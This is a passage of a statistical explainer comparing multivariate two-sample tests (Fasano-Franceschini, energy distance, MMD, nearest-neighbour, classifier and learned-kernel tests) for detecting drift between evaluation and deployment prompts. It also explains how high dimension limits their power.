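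A very simple test could have used this evidence. Average the coordinates of each point and compare the two sample means, taking the variances as known. With 40 points per sample, this has a power of about 43% with one coordinate, 72% with two and 98% with five. The Fasano-Franceschini test weakened while the problem was getting easier. (Some studies avoid this confusion by holding the total difference fixed. Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*, divide the shift in each coordinate by the square root of the number of coordinates.)

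The test loses power partly because it uses only sample points as origins. If an orthant's corner could lie anywhere, it could be moved far enough out along an added coordinate for the orthant to include nearly every value of that coordinate. Adding coordinates would then never shrink the largest gap between the two distributions' orthant probabilities. For the shift of 0.4, this gap would grow from 0.16 with one coordinate to at least 0.27 with ten.

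This larger gap appears at a corner at about −1.2 on all ten coordinates. The chance that a point from the first distribution falls below −1.2 on all ten is about 4 in ten billion, so a sample will not contain a suitable origin. In two dimensions the best corner is at about −0.3 on both coordinates, and 15% of points fall below it on both. The 1987 shortcut can therefore weaken the test a great deal in ten dimensions even if it weakens it little in two, where researchers have compared it with Peacock's test.

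The position of the corner also affects how large a sample is needed. Jacobs and Phillips dispute the claim that multivariate KS tests need exponentially many observations, citing their guarantee for dKS, whose corner can lie anywhere and whose required sample size grows only in proportion to dimension. They also show that no such general guarantee is possible when the corners must be sample points. For the Fasano-Franceschini test with independent coordinates, the orthant calculation supports the claim they dispute. Keeping 46 points in the fullest orthant around a typical origin takes samples of 1,000 in ten dimensions, about 21,500 in 20 and about 214 million in 50.

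### Where the test does well

The copula results count in the test's favour, because tests on single coordinates cannot detect such differences. When every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.6, many points are high on all coordinates or low on all of them, so they fall in two opposite orthants. With ten coordinates, more than 9% of that sample lies in the orthant where every coordinate is above its median, compared with 0.1% of the uncorrelated sample. The Cramér test uses only distances between points, which show this pattern less directly. The advantage might be smaller if only a few pairs of coordinates became correlated, because the points would then spread over many more orthants.

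Puritz and colleagues base their case for the test on this result. They argue that when means or variances differ, the marginals differ too, so separate tests on each coordinate, corrected for multiple testing, could find the drift. A multivariate test is strictly necessary only when the dependence between coordinates changes, and their test did best in that case. They conclude that it is the best choice for a general-purpose multivariate test, but caution that without theoretical results on the three tests, they cannot guarantee the same ranking for other distributions or sample sizes.

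The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which covers only two competing tests. One of them checks only for a difference in means along one direction. The conclusion also assumes that the user runs the single-coordinate tests, which a company looking for one general-purpose alarm might not do.

Distance-based tests can do well when only the dependence between variables changes. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (Rolke, 2026) compared about twenty two-sample tests on samples of 200. In the cases with equal marginals, mean power was 47% for a multivariate KS test, 77% for a distance-based test from the same family as the Cramér test, and 92% for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities between points. Rolke's KS test compares ordinary cumulative distribution functions, so it counts points in only one direction. The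 study did not include the Fasano-Franceschini test among its two-sample methods, so it doesn't directly contradict the copula results.

Hagen and colleagues tested their close variant in two to seven dimensions, looking for the smallest sample each method needed to reject the null hypothesis. Their variant needed only a modest number of observations on every dataset, while each of the other methods did badly on at least one. But the number it needed kept rising with dimension when the samples differed in spread. It also rose when one sample lay along a diagonal and the other filled the cube, though fewer than 20 observations were enough for that dataset in three dimensions. This second trend is surprising because the diagonal points stay concentrated in two orthants, and Hagen and colleagues leave it for future work.

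Their approximation uses spheres instead of orthants, which avoids the emptying altogether. With 100 points per sample and 1,000 coordinates, it distinguished the diagonal from the filled cube at least 99.6% of the time. This is an easy case, however, because the distances from a corner at one end of the diagonal range from 0 to 31.6 for points on the diagonal, but are between 17.3 and 19.3 for nearly all the points that fill the cube.

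### Prompts described by 3, 10 or 768 numbers

Suppose the support company describes each prompt by its length, the sender's years as a customer and the number of earlier requests from that sender. If these three numbers are roughly independent and each sample has 1,000 prompts, the fullest orthant around a typical prompt holds about 400 prompts from each sample. In three dimensions, the test can detect changes in how the numbers vary together, and in the power study it was not yet far behind the other tests.

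With ten numbers, a typical origin is down to 46 prompts, though the best origins still have several hundred. How well the test works then depends on the kind of drift. It may well detect new correlations between the numbers, but it is likely to be a poor choice if customers' prompts shift slightly on all ten, because the distance-based tests gain power from the extra coordinates. Samples of 1,000 are much larger than the samples of 40 in the power study, so the loss of power should begin at a higher dimension than d = 5, but no published simulation shows where. The company could find out by taking two samples from the same pool of old prompts, altering one of them by an amount that would matter, and counting how often the test rejects over a few hundred repetitions.

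If the 768 coordinates of a small embedding were independent, the most probable orthant around a typical point would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰². Embedding coordinates are correlated, but the example with two directions shows how strong the correlation must be for the orthants to fill up again. If they stay empty, a company that runs the test weekly will get two or three alarms a year whether or not its prompts have drifted.

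According to its manual, the package by Puritz and colleagues accepts data of any dimension and runs 100 shuffles by default. The statistic and p-value it returns may look ordinary even when the test has failed. One sign of failure is a statistic at its minimum. With 1,000 prompts in each sample and no tied coordinates, that minimum is 2,000, and the package prints it when no orthant holds more than one prompt. Another sign is a p-value that varies widely between 0 and 1 when the user reruns the test on the same data with different random seeds.

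## Other multivariate tests and how they compare

Many other tests avoid orthants and compare distances between points instead, which suits embeddings better. Two prompts have a distance whether 3 or 3,072 numbers describe them. Permutation tests work for all these methods, so they differ in power, cost and how much the user has to choose. (High dimension weakens them too, in ways the next section covers.)

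### Energy distance and the Cramér test

The energy distance needs three averages over pairs of prompts. One is the average distance between an evaluation prompt and a deployment prompt, and the other two are the average distances within each sample:

E = 2 × (mean distance between X and Y) − (mean distance within X) − (mean distance within Y)

The within-sample averages include each point's distance of 0 to itself. The test statistic is E × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). For whole distributions, E is 0 only if F = G. With two samples, this test is equivalent to the Cramér test, which was better than the Fasano-Franceschini test at detecting shifted means in the power study.

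The only choice is how to scale the coordinates. If one coordinate is length in characters and another is years as a customer, length accounts for nearly all of the distance, so the company should first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Computing the energy statistic takes about d × N² steps, and Stolte and colleagues found it to be among the fastest of 36 methods on a laptop.

The energy distance is more sensitive to a shift of one sample away from the other than to a change of spread. A shift increases the distances between the samples and leaves those within each sample the same, whereas a change of spread alters both. Suppose 50 independent normal coordinates have the same means in both samples, but a standard deviation of 1 in the evaluation set and 1.2 in deployment. The average distance is about 9.95 within the evaluation set, 11.94 within the deployment inputs and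 10.99 between the two. Twice the between-sample average is then only slightly more than the sum of the two within-sample averages, so E is only 0.09.

The Biswas-Ghosh test prevents this cancellation by subtracting the between-sample average from each within-sample average and squaring the two differences before adding them. Here the differences are −1.04 and 0.95, and their squares add up to about 2. But the test has low power against shifted means, and Stolte and colleagues rank it among the worst methods for detecting them.

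### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with similarity. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two points. The most common is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²))

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y. The similarity is 1 for identical prompts and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. The statistic again combines three averages:

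MMD² = (mean k within X) + (mean k within Y) − 2 × (mean k between X and Y)

The MMD formula is the energy distance formula with the signs reversed. As *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) explains, every MMD is an energy distance for some measure of dissimilarity, so the two tests differ only in that measure.

The bandwidth σ determines which differences the test detects. If σ is far larger than the distances in the data, MMD² is close to the squared distance between the two means divided by σ², and the test detects little besides shifted means. If σ is tiny, only near-duplicates have any similarity. The usual choice, the median heuristic, sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled samples. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, note that this rule has no theoretical support and can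 do badly if the samples differ at a scale far from the median distance. For example, if a bot sends the support assistant slight variations of one message, those prompts form a cluster much narrower than the median distance, and a small bandwidth would reveal them better.

The choice of kernel also affects which differences the MMD can detect. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that the MMD between two distributions is 0 only if they are identical. *Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024) uses the kernel (x·y/d + 1)⁴, which has no bandwidth to choose. This kernel is not characteristic, because it cannot separate distributions that have the same moments up to fourth order (averages of products of up to four coordinates).

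MMD also shows where the samples differ, through its witness function. Among functions of a given smoothness, this is the one whose average differs most between the samples. Its value at a point t is proportional to t's average similarity to the evaluation set minus t's average similarity to the deployment inputs. The company could sort its deployment inputs by this value and read the lowest ones, which are the prompts that the evaluation set represents worst.

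### Nearest neighbours and spanning trees

Two samples from the same distribution should be well mixed. A nearest-neighbour test pools the samples, finds the K nearest neighbours of every point and computes the share that belong to the point's own sample. A high share is evidence of drift. The Friedman-Rafsky test joins all N pooled points with a minimum spanning tree, the set of N − 1 links that connects them with the least total length, and counts the links that join points from different samples. Without drift, samples of sizes n₁ and n₂ would have 2n₁n₂/N such links on average, and a much lower count is evidence of drift.

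In the earlier example with eight prompts, four lie on a rising diagonal and four on a falling one. Five of the eight have a nearest neighbour from their own sample, compared with 3.4 expected by chance. Two of the spanning tree's seven links join prompts from different samples, compared with four expected by chance. The table compares the exact p-values.

| Test | Result for the real labels | Labellings at least as extreme | p-value |
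|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano-Franceschini | T = 0.71 | 56 of 70 | 0.80 |
| Energy distance | E = 0.85 | 52 of 70 | 0.74 |
| Friedman-Rafsky | 2 links between samples | 6 of 70 | 0.09 |

The ends of a diagonal are far apart, so two different prompts from the same sample are on average slightly further apart than two from different samples. The energy distance therefore does not detect the drift here, although it would with enough data. The spanning tree uses only the links between close neighbours, most of which run along a diagonal.

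This locality is a weakness when the means shift slightly, because the two samples then overlap almost everywhere and the mix of labels around any one point hardly changes. A larger K uses more of the data. The test again takes about d × N² steps if the program computes every distance.

A change of spread causes another cancellation. In the example with 50 coordinates, a deployment input is on average about 10.99 from an evaluation prompt and 11.94 from another deployment input, so its nearest neighbour tends to be an evaluation prompt. The nearest neighbour of an evaluation prompt also tends to be an evaluation prompt. With 250 points per sample and many more coordinates, nearly all evaluation prompts and almost no deployment inputs have a nearest neighbour from their own sample. The total is about 250 of 500, close to the 249.5 expected by chance.

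*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) avoids this by counting only the neighbours of one sample, called the reference. In the same example, about 250 evaluation prompts have a neighbour from their own sample, compared with about 125 expected by chance. This also saves time when the evaluation set is small, because the program searches for the neighbours of 1,000 prompts instead of 51,000.

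The remedy detects a difference in spread only when the deployment inputs are more spread out than the evaluation set. If they were less spread out, the count would fall towards 0, and the test rejects only when the count is high. In their experiments on spread, Zakharov and colleagues always made the other sample wider than the reference. Stolte and colleagues describe a version of the spanning-tree test without this limitation. It counts the links within each sample separately and rejects when the two counts together are far from their expected values.

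### Classifier two-sample tests

In a classifier two-sample test, the company trains a classifier on half of each sample to predict whether a prompt comes from evaluation or deployment, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If F = G, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 500 held-out prompts from each sample, the standard deviation is then 1.6 percentage points, so the test rejects F = G at the 5% level when accuracy exceeds about 52.6%.

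When testing with a classifier, the two samples should be the same size. With 1,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment inputs, a classifier that labels everything "deployment" is right 98% of the time, and one that detects a real difference may be barely more accurate.

What the test can detect depends on the classifier. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability. If the two distributions have equal means, its best fit gives every coordinate a weight of 0, however else they differ. It therefore misses a change in only spread or correlation, as the linear DiProPerm test did in the power study. Adding the squares and products of the coordinates as inputs would let it detect both. A neural network can learn such combinations itself, but it needs more training data, and the user must choose its design and training method.

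Accuracy also ignores the classifier's confidence, because it counts a confident correct answer the same as a lucky guess. The company could keep this information by instead comparing the average predicted probability in the two held-out samples.

### Learned kernels

Comparing average outputs is already a form of MMD. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for prompt x, and define a kernel as k(x, y) = f(x) × f(y). If the averages run over all pairs, the formula for MMD² reduces to

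MMD² = (mean of f over X − mean of f over Y)²

Suppose f is 1 when the classifier labels an input "evaluation" and 0 when it labels it "deployment". With held-out samples of equal size, the mean of f on the evaluation sample minus its mean on the deployment sample is 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 56% corresponds to a difference of 0.12. A classifier test is therefore an MMD test whose kernel is learned during training.

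Another approach, which Chatterjee and Ramdas mention, is to split the data and tune the kernel for high power. This can mean tuning only the bandwidth, or training a neural network that transforms the prompts before a Gaussian kernel compares them. Kübler and colleagues proposed using half the data to learn the single function whose mean differs most between the two samples, relative to its noise, and then comparing its means on the other half.

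The split is necessary because a flexible kernel can fit chance differences in the data used to train it. Testing on held-out data prevents these differences from causing false alarms but leaves fewer prompts for the test. A learned kernel is worth this loss when the drift affects only a few aspects of the prompts, because a fixed kernel would average those aspects together with everything else.

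### Avoiding the cost of permutations

Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) point out in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* that a test with 200 permutations computes its statistic 201 times. MMD needs the permutations because, like the Fasano-Franceschini statistic, it is not distribution-free. Some versions of MMD reduce computation by comparing points only within small blocks of data, but they lose a lot of power.

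Shekhar and colleagues' own solution, cross-MMD, splits each sample in two. The test estimates the witness function from the first halves and compares the function's means on the second halves, much like a t-test. If F = G, the standardised result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the threshold comes from a table. Splitting the samples reduces power by a factor of about √2, but the test is hundreds of times faster.

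The martingale test by Chatterjee and Ramdas needs no split. It pairs each evaluation prompt with a deployment input and works through the pairs in order:

1. Estimate the witness function from all earlier pairs.
2. Compute its value for the new evaluation prompt minus its value for the new deployment input.
3. Average these differences over all pairs, and divide by their estimated standard error.

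If F = G, each difference has an expected value of 0 whatever the earlier pairs were. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and a central limit theorem for such sequences shows that the result is approximately standard normal. The test rejects at the 5% level when the result exceeds 1.645. The amount of computation still grows with the square of the sample size, but the program computes the statistic only once.

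Chatterjee and Ramdas shifted the means of five coordinates in data with 10, 50 or 100 dimensions. Their test had slightly less power than MMD with 200 permutations, about the same as cross-MMD, and more than the block-based versions. Their proof doesn't cover a bandwidth chosen by the median heuristic, but in simulations with up to 500 dimensions the statistic still followed a normal distribution. Because the test works on pairs, it requires samples of equal size, and its result depends on the order of the prompts.

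With 1,000 prompts per sample, the company hardly needs these methods. The prompts form only about two million pairs, and a program can reuse their similarities for every shuffle. The methods are more useful with tens of thousands of prompts per sample.

### Results of direct comparisons

Rolke's study, which also included five-dimensional data, provides the broadest recent evidence on power. Rolke set the size of each difference so that the best method would have a power of about 80% to 90%. The table shows selected five-dimensional results, for which the reported percentages are consistent with 16 cases.

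| Test | Mean power | Cases with at least 90% of the best method's power |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 82% | 75% |
| Aslan-Zech (uses the logarithm of distance) | 74% | 69% |
| Baringhaus-Franz (same family as Cramér) | 67% | 56% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 54% | 19% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 54% | 19% |
| Friedman-Rafsky | 40% | 6% |
| Biswas-Ghosh | 38% | 19% |
| One nearest neighbour | 33% | 0% |

Rolke calls MMD the single best option for continuous two-sample data but finds that no method is best in every case. MMD, five nearest neighbours and Biswas-Ghosh formed the smallest set of tests that covered all the five-dimensional cases. Biswas-Ghosh has low average power but does well in a few cases where the others do badly, as expected of a test that avoids the cancellation.

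MMD's lead comes partly from the version Rolke used, which combines ten bandwidths. Running MMD with only the median heuristic may not give the same results. The study also did not include classifier tests, and five dimensions are far fewer than an embedding has.

Stolte and colleagues compared 36 methods on data with up to 50 dimensions and 50 to 1,000 points in the two samples combined. They had proposed none of the methods, which matters because most earlier comparisons appeared in papers that introduced a new test. They measured how often each statistic exceeded the level it reaches 5% of the time without drift, a measure similar to power. A family of distance-based tests that includes the Cramér test performed best overall, followed by a spanning-tree test that uses five trees instead of one.

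The ranking of the tests depended on how the samples differed. Tests based on distances between points, including the energy distance, did best when the means were shifted but did worse when the spread changed. One of the best tests for changes of spread was a kernel test that treats the average similarity within each sample separately, which again avoids the cancellation. A classifier test using nearest neighbours was among the worst overall, though classifier tests that use a different classifier or more data might do better.

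The earlier study by Grossi and colleagues concerned software that generates simulated particle-physics data. They measured the smallest distortion each test could detect, rather than its power, using samples of 10,000 to 100,000 points in up to 100 dimensions. In one case, the data were a mixture of five normal distributions in 20 dimensions, with 50,000 points per sample, and the distortion moved each coordinate's mean by a random amount of up to ε. The smallest detectable ε was 0.044 for MMD and 0.005 for the average of the coordinates' separate KS statistics. Computing the distribution without drift took 155 seconds for the KS average and 13,860 seconds for MMD.

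The simple average did well because the KS statistic is very sensitive to small shifts in data with several separate peaks. With a single correlated normal distribution, the two values of ε were much closer, at 0.060 and 0.048. Like any test on the marginals, the average misses a change in correlation. The MMD result applies to the polynomial kernel, and Grossi and colleagues leave a comparison with Gaussian kernels to future work.

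Their study also shows how much less powerful a general-purpose test can be than one designed for a known shift. A likelihood-ratio test, which uses the exact formulas for both distributions, detected the shift in the mixture at an ε of 0.0002. No company has such formulas for its prompts, but a company that knows what kind of drift to expect can usually find a more powerful test than any general-purpose one.

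Scaling also made a large difference. In data on particle jets, Grossi and colleagues weakened the correlations between coordinates by shuffling a fraction of the values in each one. MMD detected the change only when they shuffled about 80% of the values, but 8% was enough after they rescaled every coordinate to unit variance.

Zakharov and colleagues ran the comparison with the most dimensions, from 2 to 2,500, with 250 points per sample. When the samples had different means, MMD and Hotelling's T² test, which compares only means, had the highest power. When one sample had a larger spread, ASK-NN did best and MMD came second, while the ordinary nearest-neighbour test lost almost all its power. But in one example in *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026), the MMD and energy tests performed poorly, while the nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree tests came close to the best method.

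There is less evidence on text. Zakharov and colleagues compared embeddings of scientific abstracts written by people and by GPT-4, and most of the tests rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. Telling these abstracts apart is probably easier than detecting a gradual change in customers' questions. In the same experiment, the formula for ASK-NN's p-value did not keep the false-alarm rate at 5% on real embeddings. Computing the p-value by shuffling the labels instead brought the rate back close to 5%.

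Zakharov and colleagues also applied the tests to the hidden states of two language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. Hidden states are the vectors a model computes for its tokens. They compared the hidden states of a prompt with those of the response and used the test statistic as a score for detecting hallucinations, meaning statements that the given context doesn't support. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a hallucinated response gets a higher score than a sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

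Across three datasets and two models, ASK-NN's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 and MMD's from 0.53 to 0.73. ASK-NN had the higher AUC in five of the six comparisons, but usually by less than the stated uncertainty. The ordinary nearest-neighbour test's AUC was never more than 0.03 below ASK-NN's, so counting only one sample's neighbours helped much less here than it did with simulated changes in spread.

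### Combining several tests

Different tests miss different kinds of drift, so it makes sense to run more than one. Stolte and colleagues found that a set of four to six methods was enough for at least one to come close to the best in 90% to 95% of their scenarios. But each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the company runs Rolke's three recommended tests and raises an alarm whenever any p-value is at most 0.05, its false-alarm rate can reach 15%, and would be about 14% if the tests were independent. The rate is the same if the company runs the tests one at a time and stops at the first rejection.

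The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. If the three p-values are 0.03, 0.20 and 0.45, the corrected value is 0.09, and the company does not reject F = G. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the tests are related. It loses more power than necessary when the tests tend to reject together, which is likely because they use the same prompts.

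Permutation can account for this overlap. The program computes all three statistics for the real labels and for every shuffle, then ranks each value among all values of the same statistic, which gives every labelling three p-values. It records the smallest of the three for each labelling. The corrected p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, whose smallest p-value is no larger than that of the real labels. If two tests nearly always agree, adding the second hardly changes the result. Rolke's software can also calculate a corrected p-value for several tests together.

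Chatterjee and Ramdas offer a correction for using several kernels that doesn't require permutations. They combine the martingale statistics into one number, accounting for their covariance, and compare it with a chi-squared distribution. In an experiment with ten dimensions and 30% higher variance, combining several kernels could greatly increase power, but a mixture of Gaussian and Laplace kernels, all with the median bandwidth, did not give the same gain. Adding kernels therefore helps only if they respond to different kinds of drift.

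## How dimension limits every two-sample test

In the power study by Puritz and colleagues, the Cramér test became better at detecting shifted means as dimension rose, but in other simulations, tests of the same kind got worse. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers extend a difference from one dimension to many in different ways.

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two normal distributions that have the same variance. In one dimension, the first has mean 0 and the second has mean 1. In d dimensions, the second mean could be (1, 0, …, 0), which shifts one coordinate, or (1, 1, …, 1), which shifts all of them. One paper on MMD by Arthur Gretton and colleagues shifted all coordinates and found that power fell only slowly as dimension grew. The appendix of another paper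 by Gretton and colleagues shifted one coordinate and found that power fell fast. Neither paper gave a reason for its choice.

With unit variances, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is half the squared length of the shift. A shift of (1, 0, …, 0) gives 0.5 regardless of the number of coordinates d, while a shift of (1, 1, …, 1) gives d/2, which is 384 with 768 coordinates. Puritz and colleagues also shifted every coordinate, which is why the Cramér test could gain power in their study.

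### Fair alternatives

Reddi and colleagues call a sequence of differences between two distributions fair if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them stays constant as dimension rises. The divergence limits how well any test can tell the distributions apart, so holding it constant keeps the problem from becoming artificially easier or harder. They propose this only as a rule for designing simulations, so nobody has to estimate the divergence from data.

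They ran three experiments with MMD under this rule and tried a range of kernel bandwidths in each.

| Difference, on one coordinate only | Kernel | Result as dimension rises |
|---|---|---|
| Means of normal distributions differ by 1 | Gaussian | Power falls for every bandwidth, and the median heuristic does best |
| Means of Laplace distributions differ by 1 | Laplace | Power falls for every bandwidth, and bandwidths above the median heuristic do better |
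| Variance is 4 in one normal distribution and 1 in the other | Gaussian | Power falls for every bandwidth |

A fourth experiment, on a distance-based test of whether two sets of variables are independent, showed the same decline.

A fair alternative still becomes harder to detect as dimension grows if the analyst doesn't know which coordinates could shift. An analyst who knew that only the first coordinate could shift would ignore the others, so adding coordinates would not reduce the test's power. A general test has to allow for a shift in any direction, and every coordinate that stays the same adds noise to the distances between points.

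For the first experiment, Reddi and colleagues also calculated how the true MMD changes. Let δ be the difference between the means, σ the standard deviation of each coordinate and γ the bandwidth, with exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²) as the kernel. For a small shift,

MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (γ² × (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1))

The right-hand side is largest when γ = σ√d. The median heuristic gives a bandwidth of the same order, because the average squared distance between two points is about 2σ²d. With this choice,

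MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (e × σ² × (d + 2))

Even with the best bandwidth, MMD² shrinks like 1/d while the divergence stays constant. If the bandwidth grows more slowly than √d, MMD² shrinks exponentially. With Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, the best bandwidth is about σd, so the median heuristic chooses a bandwidth that is far too small, which makes MMD² shrink exponentially.

### Estimating a distance and testing it

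A small error in estimating MMD² doesn't give a test high power. Gretton and colleagues had earlier proved that the error in estimating MMD² from n points is of the order of 1/√n, however many coordinates the points have, which made MMD look immune to dimension. But the true value of MMD² approaches 0 as dimension rises, so a program that ignored the data and always returned 0 would estimate it more and more accurately without ever detecting drift.

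A test can detect drift reliably only if the error in its estimate is small compared with the true value. If the mean vectors differ by a distance of 0.5, all variances are 1 and the bandwidth is √d, MMD² is about 0.008 with 10 coordinates and about 0.00012 with 768.

Power falls less than these figures suggest, because the chance variation of the statistic also shrinks. With a bandwidth of this order, the contribution of the shift falls as 1/d and the standard deviation of the statistic without drift falls as 1/√d. Their ratio, which determines the power, therefore falls as 1/√d.

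Reddi and colleagues trace part of the confusion to a textbook problem in which testing is easier than estimation. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution with d coordinates to a fixed total error requires a sample that grows in proportion to d, while deciding whether the mean is 0 requires one that grows only in proportion to √d. With MMD, however, estimation gets no harder as the dimension grows, but deciding whether MMD is 0 does.

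### How many prompts a mean shift requires

A follow-up paper gives a formula for the power. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, consider two samples of n points each, from distributions that differ only in their means. Let Ψ be the length of the shift divided by the standard deviation σ, which is the same for all coordinates, and assume that the coordinates are uncorrelated. In high dimension, and after some rearrangement,

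power ≈ Φ( (nΨ²/√8 − z√d) / √(d + nΨ²) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same formula holds for MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the energy distance, and a test that compares only means.

The next table applies the formula to a shift of length 0.5. Such a shift could be half a standard deviation on a single coordinate, or 0.018 standard deviations on each of 768 coordinates.

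| Dimension | Prompts per sample for 80% power | Power with 1,000 prompts per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 120 | over 99% |
| 50 | about 230 | over 99% |
| 768 | about 810 | 91% |
| 3,072 | about 1,590 | 48% |

The formula uses a normal approximation. The exact distribution of the squared distance between the sample means gives about 130 prompts at d = 10 and 820 at d = 768. For large d the required number is close to 28√d, so it doubles when d rises from 768 to 3,072. An analyst who knew the direction of the shift in advance could project the prompts onto it and would need about 50 per sample in any dimension.

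A better statistic would not remove this limit. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for normal data with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, no test can guarantee more power than the formula gives against every shift of a given length. A test can gain power against shifts in some directions only by losing power against shifts in others.

Tests designed for means can do much worse than this limit. Hotelling's T², the classical multivariate version of the t-test, first estimates the covariance of every pair of coordinates. With 768 coordinates, there are 295,296 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate well from 1,000 prompts. Ramdas and colleagues cite a proof that the power of T² falls to the false-alarm rate as the number of coordinates approaches the sample size. MMD and the energy distance avoid this problem because they don't estimate a covariance matrix.

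The proof for MMD and the energy distance requires a bandwidth larger than the median heuristic gives, although simulations suggest that the median heuristic works equally well. The proof also excludes data in which a few directions account for most of the variance. Text embeddings often have such directions, so the figures in the table are a guide to how the required sample size grows with dimension, not a rule for how many prompts to use.

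### The worst case

High dimension makes drift much harder to detect when F and G can differ in any way than when they differ only in their means. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016) begin *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* with an argument about regions that contain no data. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The middle of the cube, where every coordinate is between 1/4 and 3/4, then contains about 1/2^d of the points. In a sample of 1,000, that is about 250 points in two dimensions, about one in ten dimensions and almost certainly none in 50. When the middle is empty, no test can tell apart samples from two distributions that differ only there.

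This argument alone shouldn't worry someone who monitors a model, because a region with no evaluation prompts or deployment inputs has little effect on the model's accuracy. The full proof, however, uses a drift that affects every region. It starts from a uniform distribution and divides the cube into small cells. Within each cell, the drift moves some probability from one part to another, in a direction chosen at random for each cell. Each cell's total stays the same, so the drift is visible only inside the cells. An analyst who doesn't know the pattern has to find cells that contain several points, but in high dimension there are far more cells than points.

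The result is a minimax rate, which describes the best that any test can guarantee in the worst case. The size of the drift, ε, is the L² distance between the two densities, meaning the square root of the integral of their squared difference. The smoothness s limits how abruptly the densities can change. With s = 1 they can have steep slopes but no jumps, and larger values require smoother densities. The smallest ε that a test can reliably detect with n points per sample is of the order of

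n^(−2s/(4s + d))

To detect a drift half as large, the company therefore needs 2^((4s + d)/(2s)) times as many prompts. For a mean shift, the factor is 4 regardless of dimension, because the power formula depends on n and Ψ only through nΨ².

| Dimension | Mean shift | Any difference, s = 1 | Any difference, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 8 times | 6 times |
| 10 | 4 times | 128 times | 23 times |
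| 50 | 4 times | about 134 million times | about 23,000 times |

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that a chi-squared test achieves this rate. The test cuts the cube into equal bins, counts each sample's points in every bin and adds up the squared differences between the counts. Their rule for choosing the number of bins shows that this means little in practice. With s = 1, ten coordinates and 1,000 points per sample, the rule cuts each coordinate in two, which makes 1,024 bins. With 50 coordinates and the same sample size, it leaves the cube as a single bin, so the two counts are always equal. It starts to cut the coordinates only at about 134 million points per sample.

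Several papers on nearest-neighbour and other tests had reported that the smallest detectable difference shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, so four times the data halves it. Those results assume a fixed pattern of difference and let only its size shrink as the samples grow. Arias-Castro and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, but they find this assumption hard to justify when both distributions are unknown. They also object that it hides how much the amount of data needed to detect a difference in the first place depends on dimension.

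The support company's prompts are unlikely to drift by a random pattern of tiny shifts within cells. If customers ask more about one product, a test may detect the change with a sample of ordinary size. But if a test on 50 or more coordinates doesn't reject, the company can't conclude that F and G are close in every respect, because no procedure could establish that with 1,000 prompts.

### What Euclidean distances miss

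The limits on mean shifts and on arbitrary differences apply to all tests. Tests based on ordinary Euclidean distance can also miss differences that are clear in the data.

The squared distance between two prompts is a sum over the coordinates. If the coordinates depend on each other only weakly, the sum divided by d settles near its expected value as d grows, just as the average of many dice rolls settles near 3.5. Let v_X and v_Y be the average variances per coordinate in the two samples. The squared distance per coordinate is then close to

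- 2v_X for two evaluation prompts
- 2v_Y for two deployment inputs
- v_X + v_Y + ‖δ‖²/d for one of each

In high dimensions, the distances between points within the evaluation set are nearly equal, as are those within the deployment sample and those between the two samples. A test based on distances can therefore detect drift only if the typical distance differs among these three groups. The typical distances depend only on the two distributions' means and total variances, so if those match, the test can detect almost no other difference.

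Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, work out when this happens to the energy distance and to MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel. Their conditions use three sums:

- A is the sum over coordinates of the squared difference in means.
- B is the absolute difference between the total variances.
- C is the sum over all pairs of coordinates of the squared difference in covariances, including each coordinate's own variance.

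| Condition as dimension rises | Power with fixed samples | Power with growing samples |
|---|---|---|
| A/d or B/d stays above 0 | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |
| A and B are both far smaller than √d/√(n₁n₂) | Substantially reduced | At most the false-alarm rate |
| The same, and C is far smaller than d | At most the false-alarm rate | At most the false-alarm rate |

The bound on A agrees with the mean-shift formula, in which power is low when nΨ² is much smaller than √d.

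If every coordinate has the same marginal distribution in both samples, A and B are both 0, as in the earlier example where only the dependence between prompt length and topic changed. Such changes are the reason to use a multivariate test, but in high dimension these tests can lose the ability to detect them. The condition on C leaves an exception. If every pair of coordinates changes from uncorrelated to a correlation of 0.6, C is about 0.36d², far larger than d.

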